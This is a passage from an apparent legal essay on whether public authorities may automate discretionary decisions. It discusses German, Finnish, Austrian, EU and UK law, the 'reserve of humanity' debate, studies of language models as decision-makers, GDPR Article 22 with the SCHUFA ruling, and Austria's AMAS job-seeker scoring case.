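That distinction makes the case hard. Fraud requires that the claimant intended to mislead the agency. Intent is a question of fact with one correct answer, which a court can review in full, and the penalty follows from it with little or no choice. In German terms there is neither discretion nor, in all likelihood, a margin of assessment, so § 35a would not have prevented automation if a statute had allowed it. Yet someone has to judge from incomplete evidence what another person was thinking, and failure to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence of that. The Finnish test addresses this problem more directly, since it would be difficult to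 maintain that a finding of intent needs no case-specific consideration. The condition in § 31a does so too, provided that the program is designed to stop when the claimant may have made an innocent mistake.

### The home grant under German, Finnish and Austrian rules

The invented city wants to automate its home-adaptation grants. Under its guideline of paying 80 per cent of the cost, the resident with arthritis would get €5,200 of the €6,500 she asked for.

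If § 35a applied, no program could issue her grant, because the ordinance leaves the amount to the city and the city's courts allow it a margin of assessment in applying the word "substantially". The 80 per cent guideline does not clearly change this. The ordinance as a whole confers discretion, but the city does not exercise it when it refuses an applicant whose income is above the limit. There is a good argument that no discretion "exists" in such a case, and the city could then automate these refusals if a legal provision allowed it. A cautious city lawyer would want that provision to name them expressly. In the rest of the procedure, software could only support an official.

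Under the Finnish rule, the city could automate more of the process under the same ordinance. An official would read the therapist's report, record that the arthritis substantially restricts the resident's life, and note any circumstance that affects the amount, such as a landlord's plan to demolish the house soon. The program would then check the income, apply the 80 per cent rate and the €8,000 ceiling, and send the decision without anyone approving it. Refusals based on income could go out without any official's involvement, as long as the city had concluded in advance that they raise no question requiring appraisal. That conclusion would be wrong in any case where the income record is out of date.

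Under the Austrian bill, the city council could itself allow full automation of the grants if they belong to the municipality's own responsibilities and no special law prevents it. The 80 per cent guideline would help the city because it fixes the discretion in advance. A points table for stairs, bathing and dressing might likewise fix the meaning of "substantially", provided the matter is simple enough to be suitable. The medical evidence is a greater obstacle. Arthritis is health data, for which the bill requires a statutory provision that meets the stricter conditions of Article 22(4) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and a city council cannot pass a statute. Without such a provision, the city could still automate parts of the procedure, but an official would have to approve the decision. If the provision existed, a program might award the resident €5,200 based on her points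 total, without any information about her landlord. If she objected, the decision would lapse, and an official would have to start again with the whole file.

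## The argument that discretion must be exercised by a human being

Legislators who allow discretion to be fixed in advance believe that a public body can weigh a whole class of cases at once. The main opposing view in Spain is that the law should keep a reserve of humanity (*reserva de humanidad*), a set of decisions that only people may take because AI is unsuited to them. Ponce Solé (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial, decisiones administrativas discrecionales totalmente automatizadas y alcance del control judicial*, compares the idea with Spanish civil-service law, which reserves public powers to career officials because their protected status helps them withstand political and private pressure. He argues that a human, who could be assisted by software, should take the final decision wherever an authority has room to evaluate, whether in judging vague conditions or in choosing the outcome.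 Parliament could make exceptions by statute if it showed that they respect the right to good administration.

### The case for a reserve of humanity

Ponce Solé disagrees with the traditional view among Spanish lawyers that discretion is a free choice between options to which the law is indifferent. Good administration, as European and Spanish courts understand it, obliges officials to gather the necessary information, weigh every relevant factor, ignore irrelevant ones and give reasons consistent with the file. On this view, the city owes the resident with arthritis careful consideration of her own situation, as well as an amount between zero and €8,000.

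A program of fixed rules cannot look at an applicant's case in this way, because its programmers settled the answer before she applied. Ponce Solé treats this as fettering discretion, and cites the English case *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, where the judges held that someone with a statutory discretion must not "shut his ears" to an application. He finds a Spanish parallel in a 2015 ruling on medicine prices. A statute had given the authority discretion in revising certain prices, but a government decree reduced the revision to a calculation with a single parameter, and the Supreme Court annulled that part of the decree.

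The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* objects to automated decisions on eligibility and sanctions because statistical models generalise from past cases. It argues that governing through statistical regularities mishandles atypical cases and weakens people's claim to individual consideration. Lecture slides from the Carlos III University of Madrid argue that human dignity gives people a constitutional right to have a decision take into account anything singular about them that prevents a rule from being applied automatically.

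Ponce Solé's most distinctive premise concerns empathy, which he defines as the capacity to understand other people, including their difficulties and vulnerabilities, and to adapt one's behaviour accordingly. He separates it from sympathy and compassion, which could make an official partial. He thinks an official who can see a case from several perspectives will be more impartial. Machines do not fall ill, age or die, so he argues that they can only imitate this understanding.

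Ponce Solé connects empathy with abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's name for guessing at an explanation of something puzzling. He argues that software can deduce a result from a rule or induce a pattern from data, but cannot make such guesses, because they draw on common sense and lived experience. Suppose the therapist's report records that the resident "bathes independently", while the resident's own letter mentions that she has not used the bathtub since March. An official might guess that she washes at the sink and was too embarrassed to tell the therapist.

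The remaining premises concern the relationship between the person who decides and the person affected. The right to be heard before an unfavourable decision is worth little unless the listener can change their mind. Someone must also be accountable for the decision. Ponce Solé cites McCann, another opponent of automated discretion, who fears that officials would hide behind the machine and lose the moral commitment that discretion demands.

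The argument can therefore hold even if software makes fewer mistakes than people. Ponce Solé concedes that people tire, have biases and decide like cases differently. He claims that the resident is entitled to a decision by someone who can understand her situation, can be persuaded by her reasons, and will answer for the result.

### Officials also decide by category

Much of an official's working day is routine. A caseworker with forty files reads the diagnosis, checks the care grade, applies the 80 per cent guideline and moves on. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points to evidence that experts, including judges, may act in ways that resemble simple rules. If so, a system that generalises differs from an official only in degree.

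Paul Craig, the English administrative lawyer on whom Ponce Solé relies, explains that a public body may apply its own policy as long as the applicant can contest its application to her case. The body even needs good reasons to depart from the policy. The law therefore requires the body to remain open to exceptions, but not to appraise every case afresh. Ivo Pilving, writing about an Estonian bill on automation, similarly argues that an algorithm's answer can only be provisional, and that the authority must be able, and obliged, to depart from it when unforeseen circumstances make that fair. Eduardo Gamero, one of Ponce Solé's Spanish opponents, goes further and sees no objection in principle to using a well-designed system to adapt decisions to circumstances, if that is the best way to use the discretion in a particular field.

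Human decisions on like cases also vary a great deal. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and Das (2026) found that frontline workers override policy recommendations most often on Mondays and early in the fiscal year. Some of this may be sensible. Their model treats exceptions as a limited stock that has to last for a fixed period, so the threshold for granting one should change with how many are left. More urgent cases may also arrive after a weekend. But a resident's chance of getting an exception would then depend partly on the date of her application.

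Legal reasoning shows similar variation. Eric Posner, a law professor in Chicago, has compared how human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture he gave in April 2026, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

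A review in Jotwell of an article by Re and Solow-Niederman describes a contrast between "equitable justice", which judges deliver case by case within recognised bounds, and "codified justice", which comes from applying a standard procedure to the facts. An applicant could reasonably prefer codified justice if equitable justice depends heavily on which official gets her file. This means that Ponce Solé is comparing software with officials at their best, but it does not refute him, since unequal treatment is itself an error of discretion that courts can correct.

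### What the systems of 2026 do with individual circumstances

Ponce Solé limits his conclusions to the technology of March 2024, when he last updated his article. His division of AI into fixed rules and statistics does not fit language models well. A language model can read a letter about a landlord's demolition plans and change its proposal accordingly, even though no programmer listed that circumstance.

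*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) addresses the traditional complaint that machines cannot spot features of a case that are new but intuitively relevant. Its experiments suggest that machines may now be able to do so, and that judgements about rule violations need not get worse when no human is involved.

*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more demanding test, based on 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three versions of the judgment: one giving the court's actual decision, one rigidly applying the statute regardless of circumstances, and one arguing from the story on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers gave current models 128 of the cases without the outcome and measured which judgment each answer was closest to. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was closest to the court's decision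 in 120 cases, and seven of its eight misses were closer to the rigid judgment. Small open-weight models did much worse and erred mostly towards unsupported grounds.

These results are evidence against the claim that software can only apply the standard answer, but weaker evidence than the score suggests. The models received a prepared file with the relevant statutes and comparable precedents, whereas a caseworker has to find out what matters. Tu and colleagues compared outcomes and sentences rather than the quality of the arguments. The cases were also public, so some models may have been trained on them, even though the researchers changed the names. Even the best model's errors, though rare, mostly went in the direction Ponce Solé would predict.

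It is less clear whether models respond to hardship. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges, using an appeal in a war-crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, while sympathy did influence the judges. In his lecture, Posner compared the models to law students, who also apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. But sympathy for the defendant is usually irrelevant to an appeal on a point of law, so the model may have been right. The home-adaptation ordinance makes hardship relevant, and the experiment does not show how a model behaves when the law requires it to consider suffering.

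Language models have done less well in studies of social services. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested off-the-shelf models on deciding which homeless people should get help first. The models matched neither the official points system nor the decisions of experienced caseworkers. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a locally run model could not reliably pick out the relevant notes in long, complicated child-welfare cases, because what counts as relevant changes as a family's situation does. Stronger models might do better on both tasks, but they would still lack information that nobody had recorded. A caseworker may remember, for example, that a mother stopped answering the phone the last time she was in trouble.

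Systems are therefore no longer limited to applying generalisations fixed in advance. The argument can still rest on a narrower premise, that software is weakest when the decisive circumstance is missing from the file or has changed since someone recorded it.

### Does the decision-maker have to feel anything?

Covilla replies in a footnote that the duty to examine the context of the facts already includes part of what Ponce Solé calls empathy. If the resident is in pain and ashamed of needing help, the city must take this into account because it is relevant, and a system might do so without feeling anything. Courts ask whether an official overlooked something, not whether she was moved.

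Ponce Solé could reply that feeling makes people notice things. He relies on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who argued that people without emotional responses reason worse. This is a good argument about people, but it does not establish that every possible decision-maker needs emotions to notice what matters. Empathy is also uneven. Officials may find it easier to imagine the life of an applicant who resembles them, and may feel less empathy for a resident who writes awkward letters.

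His argument about the danger of imitation is stronger. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a simple program that played a therapist, and found that people, including his secretary, came to trust it. A warmly worded refusal letter written by a machine could lead the resident to believe that somebody had understood her and still said no, so she might not appeal.

The capacity to be moved by reasons raises a similar difficulty. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has one model write arguments for each side of a legal dispute and another decide who should win. A system that ignored the arguments would make a hearing pointless, but one that followed whichever argument was better written would be worse in some ways, because it would favour residents whose relatives can help them write well. The city needs a decision-maker that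 responds to the merits of an objection, which it can test for in software and, less easily, in officials.

### Who can answer for the decision

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) explain why responsibility has to end with people. Bureaucracies control their members through promotion, dismissal and, in extreme cases, prison. These measures work because people value their time, income and standing. Software has none of these to lose, so nobody can hold it responsible in a way that changes its behaviour.

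The responsibility need not fall on the person at the desk. Schmitz and Bryson describe the traditional bargain of public service, in which officials give up much of their freedom and in return carry little blame for decisions that comply with the rules. Responsibility then passes up a chain of superiors to elected politicians. The head of the housing office could answer for a system in the same way, if she can check whether it works. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears, and they attribute it to design decisions that an institution could have made differently.

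This answers McCann's worry only in part. The head of the office is responsible for several hundred decisions, and perhaps for an acceptable average error rate, but she may never have heard of the resident. Responsibility at that level also tends to take effect only after the harm is done. Michigan's unemployment agency was accountable for its automated fraud findings from the start, yet it still issued thousands of false ones. An official who has to sign a particular accusation has a reason to hesitate before it goes out.

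### Covilla's middle position

Covilla accepts that much discretionary work needs human analysis and an understanding of context. But he would let a system make choices alone when they already rest on patterns, such as which fruit vendor to inspect, since an inspector may pick one merely because she remembers walking past the shop.

He sets limits on full automation. Software should not make decisions that could harm the rights of the person concerned. It can choose which vendor to inspect but not impose the sanction. It should not make policy choices, only technical assessments based on patterns or statistics, such as some authorisations in the electricity sector. In public procurement, it could help an official by suggesting award criteria based on earlier contracts, but the authority would have to decide what to buy and for how much. A human should also decide any appeal.

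Under Covilla's test, the city could use a model to choose which completed bathrooms to inspect and in what order the therapist visits applicants. The model could not decide whether to award the grant, because the decision could be a refusal. A system that could only approve applications, and passed all others to an official, might satisfy the test.

The main weakness of this position is its assumption that choosing whom to inspect does not affect rights. A vendor who is inspected every week because the data contain many earlier inspections of his street bears a burden, and each inspection adds to the data used to justify the next. Technical and policy questions are also hard to separate. Deciding whether a care grade of two or three counts as a "substantial" restriction affects how many people the city helps, even though it looks like a technical question. Still, Covilla's approach is better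 than a general reserve in one respect, because it makes human involvement depend on how much an error would harm the person affected.

### Whether software would be easier to scrutinise

Some writers argue that well-designed AI could make public decisions more open to criticism. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this "scrutability", meaning how easily courts, parliaments and the public can understand an administrative action and find out who is responsible for it. He expects the most from AI in high-volume decisions with fairly definite criteria, such as whether a medical condition meets a statutory definition of disability. An agency could measure error and bias rates by sampling, and a language model could explain to each applicant why she received less than she asked for.

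AI systems have an advantage over human officials because a city can rerun their decisions with different facts. If a resident suspects that her criticism of the mayor influenced the outcome, the city can remove the criticism from the file and run the system again a hundred times. Nobody can do this with a caseworker, who remembers the file and may not know her own motives. Covilla also notes that the reasons officials give may hide political considerations.

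So far the advantage is mostly potential. Daniel Ho told Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, that people know "surprisingly little" about how legal AI systems perform and what mistakes they make. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its decision, and Ponce Solé regards a discretionary decision without genuine reasons as arbitrary. If an office bought a system and never tested it, its process would be harder to examine than before, because it could no longer ask the caseworker to explain a decision.

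### The same outcome for the same reasons

Suppose that an official and a language model both assess every application for a home-adaptation grant and always reach the same amount and give the same reasons, word for word. One resident gets €5,200 and a letter explaining the 80 per cent guideline and why her circumstances do not justify an exception. The city no longer has a record of whether the official or the model wrote the letter. If the model wrote it, has she lost anything?

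The resident has not lost money or an explanation. If the model would match the official in every possible case, she has not lost individual consideration in any practical sense either, because any fact that would have changed the official's answer would also have changed the model's. But a city could know only that a real system has agreed with the official so far, so she loses some assurance that the model would have detected anything exceptional about her case.

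One answer is that the model's stated reasons are not its real reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an accurate prediction of a good judge's decision would come from correlations between features such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. On this view, the letter to the resident contains the right words, but they had nothing to do with why she got €5,200. This usually matters a lot, because a system that reaches results for the wrong reasons will eventually reach wrong results. But the thought experiment excludes wrong results, and it is then hard to say how the different process harms her. If it does wrong her, so would an official who decides on a hunch and finds the justification afterwards.

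She no longer has someone who made the choice and can be confronted with it. The official could explain herself, regret the decision or admit that she had hesitated over the exception. Posner had something like this in mind when he said that in very close cases he wants "a human to flip the coin", because people can then argue with the choice. Another argument is that a person should be judged by someone who lives under the same laws and could one day need a level shower too.

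This loss is real, but it matters more in some cases than in others. Many applicants never speak to the official who decides, and some would rather not describe to a stranger how they wash. A resident who receives most of the money has little reason to mind that no person made the decision. The loss would matter much more if the decision forced her to leave her home, or if the case concerned the removal of a child, because people who suffer such a decision often want someone to face them.

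The other losses fall on people outside the case. An official who has written the same letter fifty times may tell the council that €8,000 no longer pays for a shower. Officials may also refuse to carry out an unjust instruction. Because the thought experiment holds the decisions constant, it leaves out everything else that officials do.

### What better systems would leave in place

Ponce Solé ties much of his case to the present state of technology. He mentions a proposal by Damasio and a co-author to give machines a sense of vulnerability, from which something like feelings might develop, although he does not expect this soon. Better systems could remove the objections about rigid rules, missed circumstances and poor guesses, which language models have already weakened. Opaque reasoning might also become less of a problem if researchers learn to check how a model reached its answer.

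Officials can blame the AI system for decisions unless their office gives someone the power to correct it and makes that person responsible for using that power. Better models would not change this.

Improvements in AI could strengthen one objection to automating discretion. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued that public services benefit when their staff have different moral dispositions. A strict caseworker and a lenient one can question each other's decisions. If every office uses the same excellent model, its remaining mistakes will affect everyone in the same position, and fewer colleagues will be left to notice them.

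Accuracy also cannot settle value choices. The city has to decide whether to pay part of the cost of a shower for many people or the full cost for a few, and neither answer is a mistake. Caputo warns of "values laundering", in which a system's apparent neutrality hides such a choice, and insists that democratic institutions must make it. But the council could make this choice once and publish it, so the objection requires people to write the rules but not to decide each application.

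If people have a claim to a human judge for its own sake, that claim would hold however much the technology improved. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection would also still apply, because he considers AI judges undesirable in concept and not merely beyond current technology. Either view is a reason to keep a reserve of humanity even if a system never made mistakes. Someone who rejects both should want the reserve only where systems still perform worse than officials or where nobody would be answerable for them.

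## When preparing a decision amounts to making it

Most software in public offices leaves the last step to an official. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that decision-support programs have spread to many fields in Germany, where they face few legal obstacles. A city could therefore accept every argument for human decision-makers, keep a caseworker at the end of the process, and still give software nearly all the work that comes before her decision. The decision would count as AI-assisted even if she had little left to decide. Administrative law treats the earlier steps of a procedure as preparatory acts, which feed into a later decision and have no legal effect of their own.

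### Why courts wait for the final decision

In December 1980, the European Commission sent the American computer maker IBM a letter saying it had opened competition proceedings against the company. The letter came with a statement of objections, which lists the Commission's charges. IBM believed the whole procedure was unlawful and sued without waiting for the outcome. It lost, and the Court of Justice's *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981) became a leading EU ruling on when someone can challenge one step of a longer procedure.

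The Court judged an act by its effects, regardless of its form. People can challenge an act if it has binding legal effects that distinctly change their legal position. In a procedure with several stages, normally only the final act, which fixes the authority's position, does this. The statement of objections obliged IBM to defend itself, but the Court regarded this as an ordinary effect of any procedural step. It called the increased risk of a fine "merely a consequence of fact".

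The Court reasoned that early review would have forced judges to rule on questions on which the Commission had not yet taken a position. It also thought that IBM lost no protection by waiting, because the company could still raise any defect in the preparation when it challenged the final decision. An intermediate act can be reviewed early if it changes someone's legal position and also concludes a special procedure of its own. The Court left open whether judges could step in early if an act lacked even the appearance of legality. German law has a similar rule, under which people can generally challenge procedural acts only together with the decision on the merits.

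In the home-adaptation example, the resident with arthritis could not sue over the therapist's report or a program's summary of it. She would have to wait for the city's letter. Her position might be different if the ordinance let an independent medical panel make a binding decision on whether her impairment was "substantial".

For paper files this is a sensible rule, since the city could not function if courts reviewed every memo. But it protects people only if they can find out what went wrong in the preparation. IBM had received the statement of objections, whereas the resident may never learn that a program left her letter out of its summary of her file. She could not then raise the omission when challenging the final decision. French law reduces this problem by requiring authorities to give people detailed information about how, and how much, an algorithm contributed to a decision, even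 if it did not replace the official (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025, *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*). The other difficulty is that the IBM test disregards factual consequences, which are the only kind a recommendation has.

### From triage to draft

Suppose the city uses software at every stage of the resident's application for a €6,500 shower. The program first triages new applications and marks hers as low urgency because her form mentions no recent fall. This is not a refusal, but if the grant budget runs out in October, the people at the end of the queue will get no money that year. Triage also determines whom officials scrutinise. Hubková (2024), in *EU administrative decision-making delegated to machines*, describes a pilot in which the Commission's agriculture department used satellite monitoring and AI to detect possible breaches of subsidy rules. Officials can examine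 an alert critically, but nothing prompts them to check a field that did not trigger one.

A search tool finds the guidelines and earlier decisions that bear on a case. If it returns five refusals and misses the one grant to a tenant whose landlord planned to demolish the house, the caseworker will think that no such grant exists. She is free to keep searching but has no reason to. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that British asylum officials saved an average of 37 minutes per case with an assistant that finds and summarises country information. The officials reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of their queries, though they could report only the gaps they noticed. The Home Office designed the tool so that officials still had to open the full policy document, partly to avoid overreliance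 on it.

Whoever summarizes a file decides what matters in it, but whether a fact is relevant is a legal question that the ordinance leaves to the city. If the summary keeps the therapist's remark that the resident "bathes independently" but drops the resident's letter about the unused bathtub, the caseworker will decide a different case from the one in the file. She will not suspect that the letter is missing, though she might have suspected an incorrect sentence.

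Scores reduce the file still further, to a figure such as a 78 per cent probability of approval. The caseworker cannot tell from the figure which facts produced it, so she will find it hard to correct for an outdated fact. The cut-offs also partly determine the decision. If the screen shows every score under 40 per cent in red, applicants at 39 and 41 will look very different to her, although their scores are nearly the same.

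When a system recommends an outcome, such as a grant of €5,200, the caseworker's legal discretion is unchanged, but in practice she now chooses between accepting the figure and departing from it. Departing usually takes more work, because she has to explain herself or ask a superior.

A draft decision also supplies the reasons. Officials often discover that a refusal is weak when they try to justify it in writing. If the draft already contains a justification, the caseworker is more likely to check only whether it sounds plausible, and most competent drafts sound plausible.

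Hubková notes that such outputs may form "an important part, or even the core" of the later decision, although nobody has given the system any power to decide. Losses also add up, because each tool works from the previous one's output. If search, summary and draft each lose 5% of unusual circumstances, and their errors are independent, about one in seven such circumstances will be missing from the letter that the caseworker signs, even though no single step would look alarming in a test.

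### When a score is itself the decision

Data-protection law takes these practical effects into account. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Many authorities and companies long assumed that a human signature was enough to avoid this article.

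The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this assumption in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to banks. Someone had asked the company to disclose information about a score and erase it, and the Hessian data-protection authority refused to order the company to do so. SCHUFA argued that it only supplies a number and that the bank decides. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

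The Court reached this result by applying the three conditions of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover measures that seriously affect someone without changing their legal position, and concluded that a credit score can be such a measure. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Finally, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor, so the score significantly affected the applicant.

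The CJEU also reasoned that treating the score as a mere preparatory act would keep applicants from getting meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, which they have a right to demand. If only the bank's act counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank could not provide it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

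The SCHUFA ruling did not overturn the IBM case, because the two concern different questions. IBM determines when a person can ask a court to annul an act, and SCHUFA determines when the GDPR's protections apply. A score can therefore be a preparatory step under IBM and a decision under the GDPR. Its classification as a decision matters because the CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it. A public body would usually need a law that authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards, even if a caseworker signs the letter afterwards.

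It is less clear that the ruling covers a city that both calculates the score and uses it. The city would hold all the information itself, so the gap in protection that worried the Court would be smaller. However, the broad reading of "decision" does not depend on two organisations being involved, and it would be odd if an authority could avoid Article 22 by calculating the score itself.

### Proving that the official relied on the score

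Under the SCHUFA test, whether a score counts as a decision depends almost entirely on how the recipient behaves. A score always comes from automated processing, so the remaining dispute is whether the later decision draws strongly on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out shortly after the judgment that the score counted as a decision because of a finding of fact about the banks.

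Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report Silvano's criticism that the Court replaced an objective criterion, whether a human took part, with an uncertain one, whether the human had a significant influence. Such influence may be difficult to prove, and without clear benchmarks the test could weaken the legal protection it was supposed to strengthen. The resident, for instance, knows only her own case and would have to learn from the city how often its caseworkers refuse applicants with low scores.

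Even with the city's records, the evidence would be ambiguous. Suppose caseworkers refused 190 of 200 applicants with low scores. This could look like strong reliance on the scores, but if caseworkers who had never seen them would have refused 185 of the same people, the scores changed very little. The city could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of cases and comparing the results. An office that does not run this comparison cannot really answer the question the CJEU asked. Two offices could also buy the same program and fall under different rules because one has busier staff.

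Still, the older criterion was easy to apply mainly because it was easy to satisfy. An authority could meet it by having an employee press a button. A test that catches this arrangement seems preferable, even if it is uncertain in borderline cases, provided that the authority has to show how it uses its scores. The GDPR supports placing this burden on the authority, since it requires whoever processes personal data to demonstrate compliance.

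### What counts as meaningful human involvement

To avoid Article 22, an authority needs what lawyers call meaningful human involvement, which is participation by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. The main regulatory text, the EU national data-protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), warns organisations against fabricating this involvement. A decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result.

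Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision. A caseworker who may depart from a recommendation, but whose manager asks her to explain it each time, has less authority than her job description suggests. The reviewer also needs competence, which includes knowing the ordinance and having some understanding of what the system cannot take into account. She should consider all the relevant data, so seeing only the score and a summary is not enough. The organisation should also record how much humans are involved and at what stage. In guidance on the UK's earlier rules, the Information Commissioner's Office added that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation and take other factors into account.

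The guidelines cover time in less detail, but a caseworker who has one afternoon to review forty files can make little use of her authority and competence. Human involvement must also take place before the decision affects the person. A manager who checks 2 per cent of the letters each quarter may improve the system, but she has not taken part in the decisions behind the rest.

National Law Review reports that a European data-protection authority fined a platform company that deactivated accounts when its system detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The company can still appeal. No human had assessed the deactivations, so the decision did not address the harder case of a person routinely approving the system's recommendations. According to the article, a nominal review would probably not be sufficient either, and the reviewer would need enough information, authority and ability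 to depart from the recommendation. Hubková writes that the CJEU similarly requires security services that analyse traffic and location data automatically to have a person re-examine a match individually, by non-automated means, before taking a measure against someone.

### The British version

The UK kept the GDPR in domestic law when it left the EU, but has since replaced Article 22 with four articles. Article 22A defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. Article 22B prohibits significant decisions of this kind that use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, unless the person explicitly consents or the decision meets stricter legal conditions, including a substantial public interest.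 Article 22C requires safeguards for those that remain allowed. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes UK safeguards that have applied since 5 February 2026. They give a person affected by an automated decision the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Huq emphasises that these rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influences the outcome. For ordinary personal data, the UK has reversed the EU's default. A public body does not need one of the EU's three exceptions to automate a decision under data-protection law, though it still needs the statutory power to take that decision.

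The British text also focuses on the final decision and the person who takes it, whereas under SCHUFA the score itself can count as a decision. If a caseworker in Leeds reads the whole file, thinks about it and then nearly always follows the score, that involvement might well count as meaningful, and the safeguards would not apply. A court could still find that the score played the determining role if a caseworker in Linz did the same. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, since the CJEU gave it after Brexit. The government could also widen the difference through Article 22D, for instance by declaring a particular form of review always meaningful.

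### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems based primarily on their purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and systems that help officials examine asylum applications. The list would probably cover a program that prepares decisions on home-adaptation grants. Developers of high-risk systems must, for instance, document them thoroughly and design them so that people can oversee them. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that public bodies must also assess the effect of such a system on fundamental rights before using it.

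Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it does not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This can be the case when the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or only prepares for an assessment. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, give examples of preparatory tasks, such as indexing, searching and processing text with file-handling software, and translating initial documents.

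Indexing the resident's file would clearly be preparatory. A triage tool that decides who gets a careful examination probably would not be, because it influences outcomes. Summarization tools are harder to classify. They process text, like the examples in the recitals, but a tool that selects which parts of a medical report the caseworker sees can materially influence whether she finds the impairment "substantial". On a careful reading, a tool used early in the procedure qualifies for the exemption only if its possible effect on the later assessment is small. A developer with a commercial interest in the exemption may be inclined to interpret it more broadly.

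The Act limits the exemption by treating a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people, so a system that scores the resident's need or honesty cannot qualify as preparatory. A summary tool would also lose the exemption if it began to evaluate her, for example by commenting that her account seems exaggerated. Before putting a system on the market, the developer must document why it considers the system exempt, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. But the developer judges its own product first, based on its intended use. If a caseworker stops reading files because the summaries are convenient, the tool can become more than preparatory without any change to the software.

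Kastanas and Pavlidis read Article 6(3) somewhat differently, as tying a system's classification to its actual use and consequences. That would be a better rule, but the article's four situations refer to the intended task. Their criticism of the Act's asymmetry is convincing. A listed system can escape the high-risk rules if its effects are small, but an unlisted system does not automatically come under them if its effects turn out to be severe.

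The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for Annex III systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, the main applicable rules are Article 22 GDPR and national administrative law.

### Austria's scores for job-seekers

In 2016, the Austrian employment service, the AMS, began developing AMAS, a model to estimate job-seekers' chances on the labour market. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the model estimates the probability that a person will be in work for a certain number of days within a certain future period. It uses age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities, occupation, career history, the regional labour market and how long the person has been with the AMS. The result puts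 the person in a group with high, medium or low chances.

The AMS wanted its advisers to use the model from 1 January 2021. They were to discuss the result with the job-seeker, decide on the group themselves and work out a support strategy. If the job-seeker disagreed with the assessment, the adviser had to record this. The model did not consider motivation, addiction, debts or housing, so an adviser could learn important things from the conversation that the score did not reflect. But the group could shape what help the AMS offered, and an adviser with a short appointment might well accept the model's result.

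The Austrian data-protection authority made this argument in August 2020, when it prohibited the system from its planned start date unless the AMS found a suitable legal basis by then. It conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but could not rule out that some would rely on the profile alone. The Federal Administrative Court, a lower court in Austria, annulled the prohibition that December. It pointed to the guidelines and training, and held that Article 22 covers only decisions made without any human intervention.

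The Verwaltungsgerichtshof waited for the SCHUFA ruling and two weeks later, on 21 December 2023, overturned the lower court's judgment. It applied SCHUFA to an agency that both produced and used its scores, so the reasoning does not require a separate company to produce them. The advisers' final say did not prevent AMAS from being an automated decision, because the separation between score and decision might be purely formal. Instructions and training might justify assuming that advisers would not rely on the score alone, but they did not rule out that it would be decisive in practice.

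The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not find that AMAS was decisive. It sent the case back for an oral hearing because the lower court had never established which other factors advisers would consider, how much weight these would have, or exactly how advisers were supposed to use the result. The case illustrates the difficulty with the SCHUFA test. The authority had banned the system before its compulsory introduction, so there was no settled practice to examine, and the lower court would have to judge largely by the design of the procedure.

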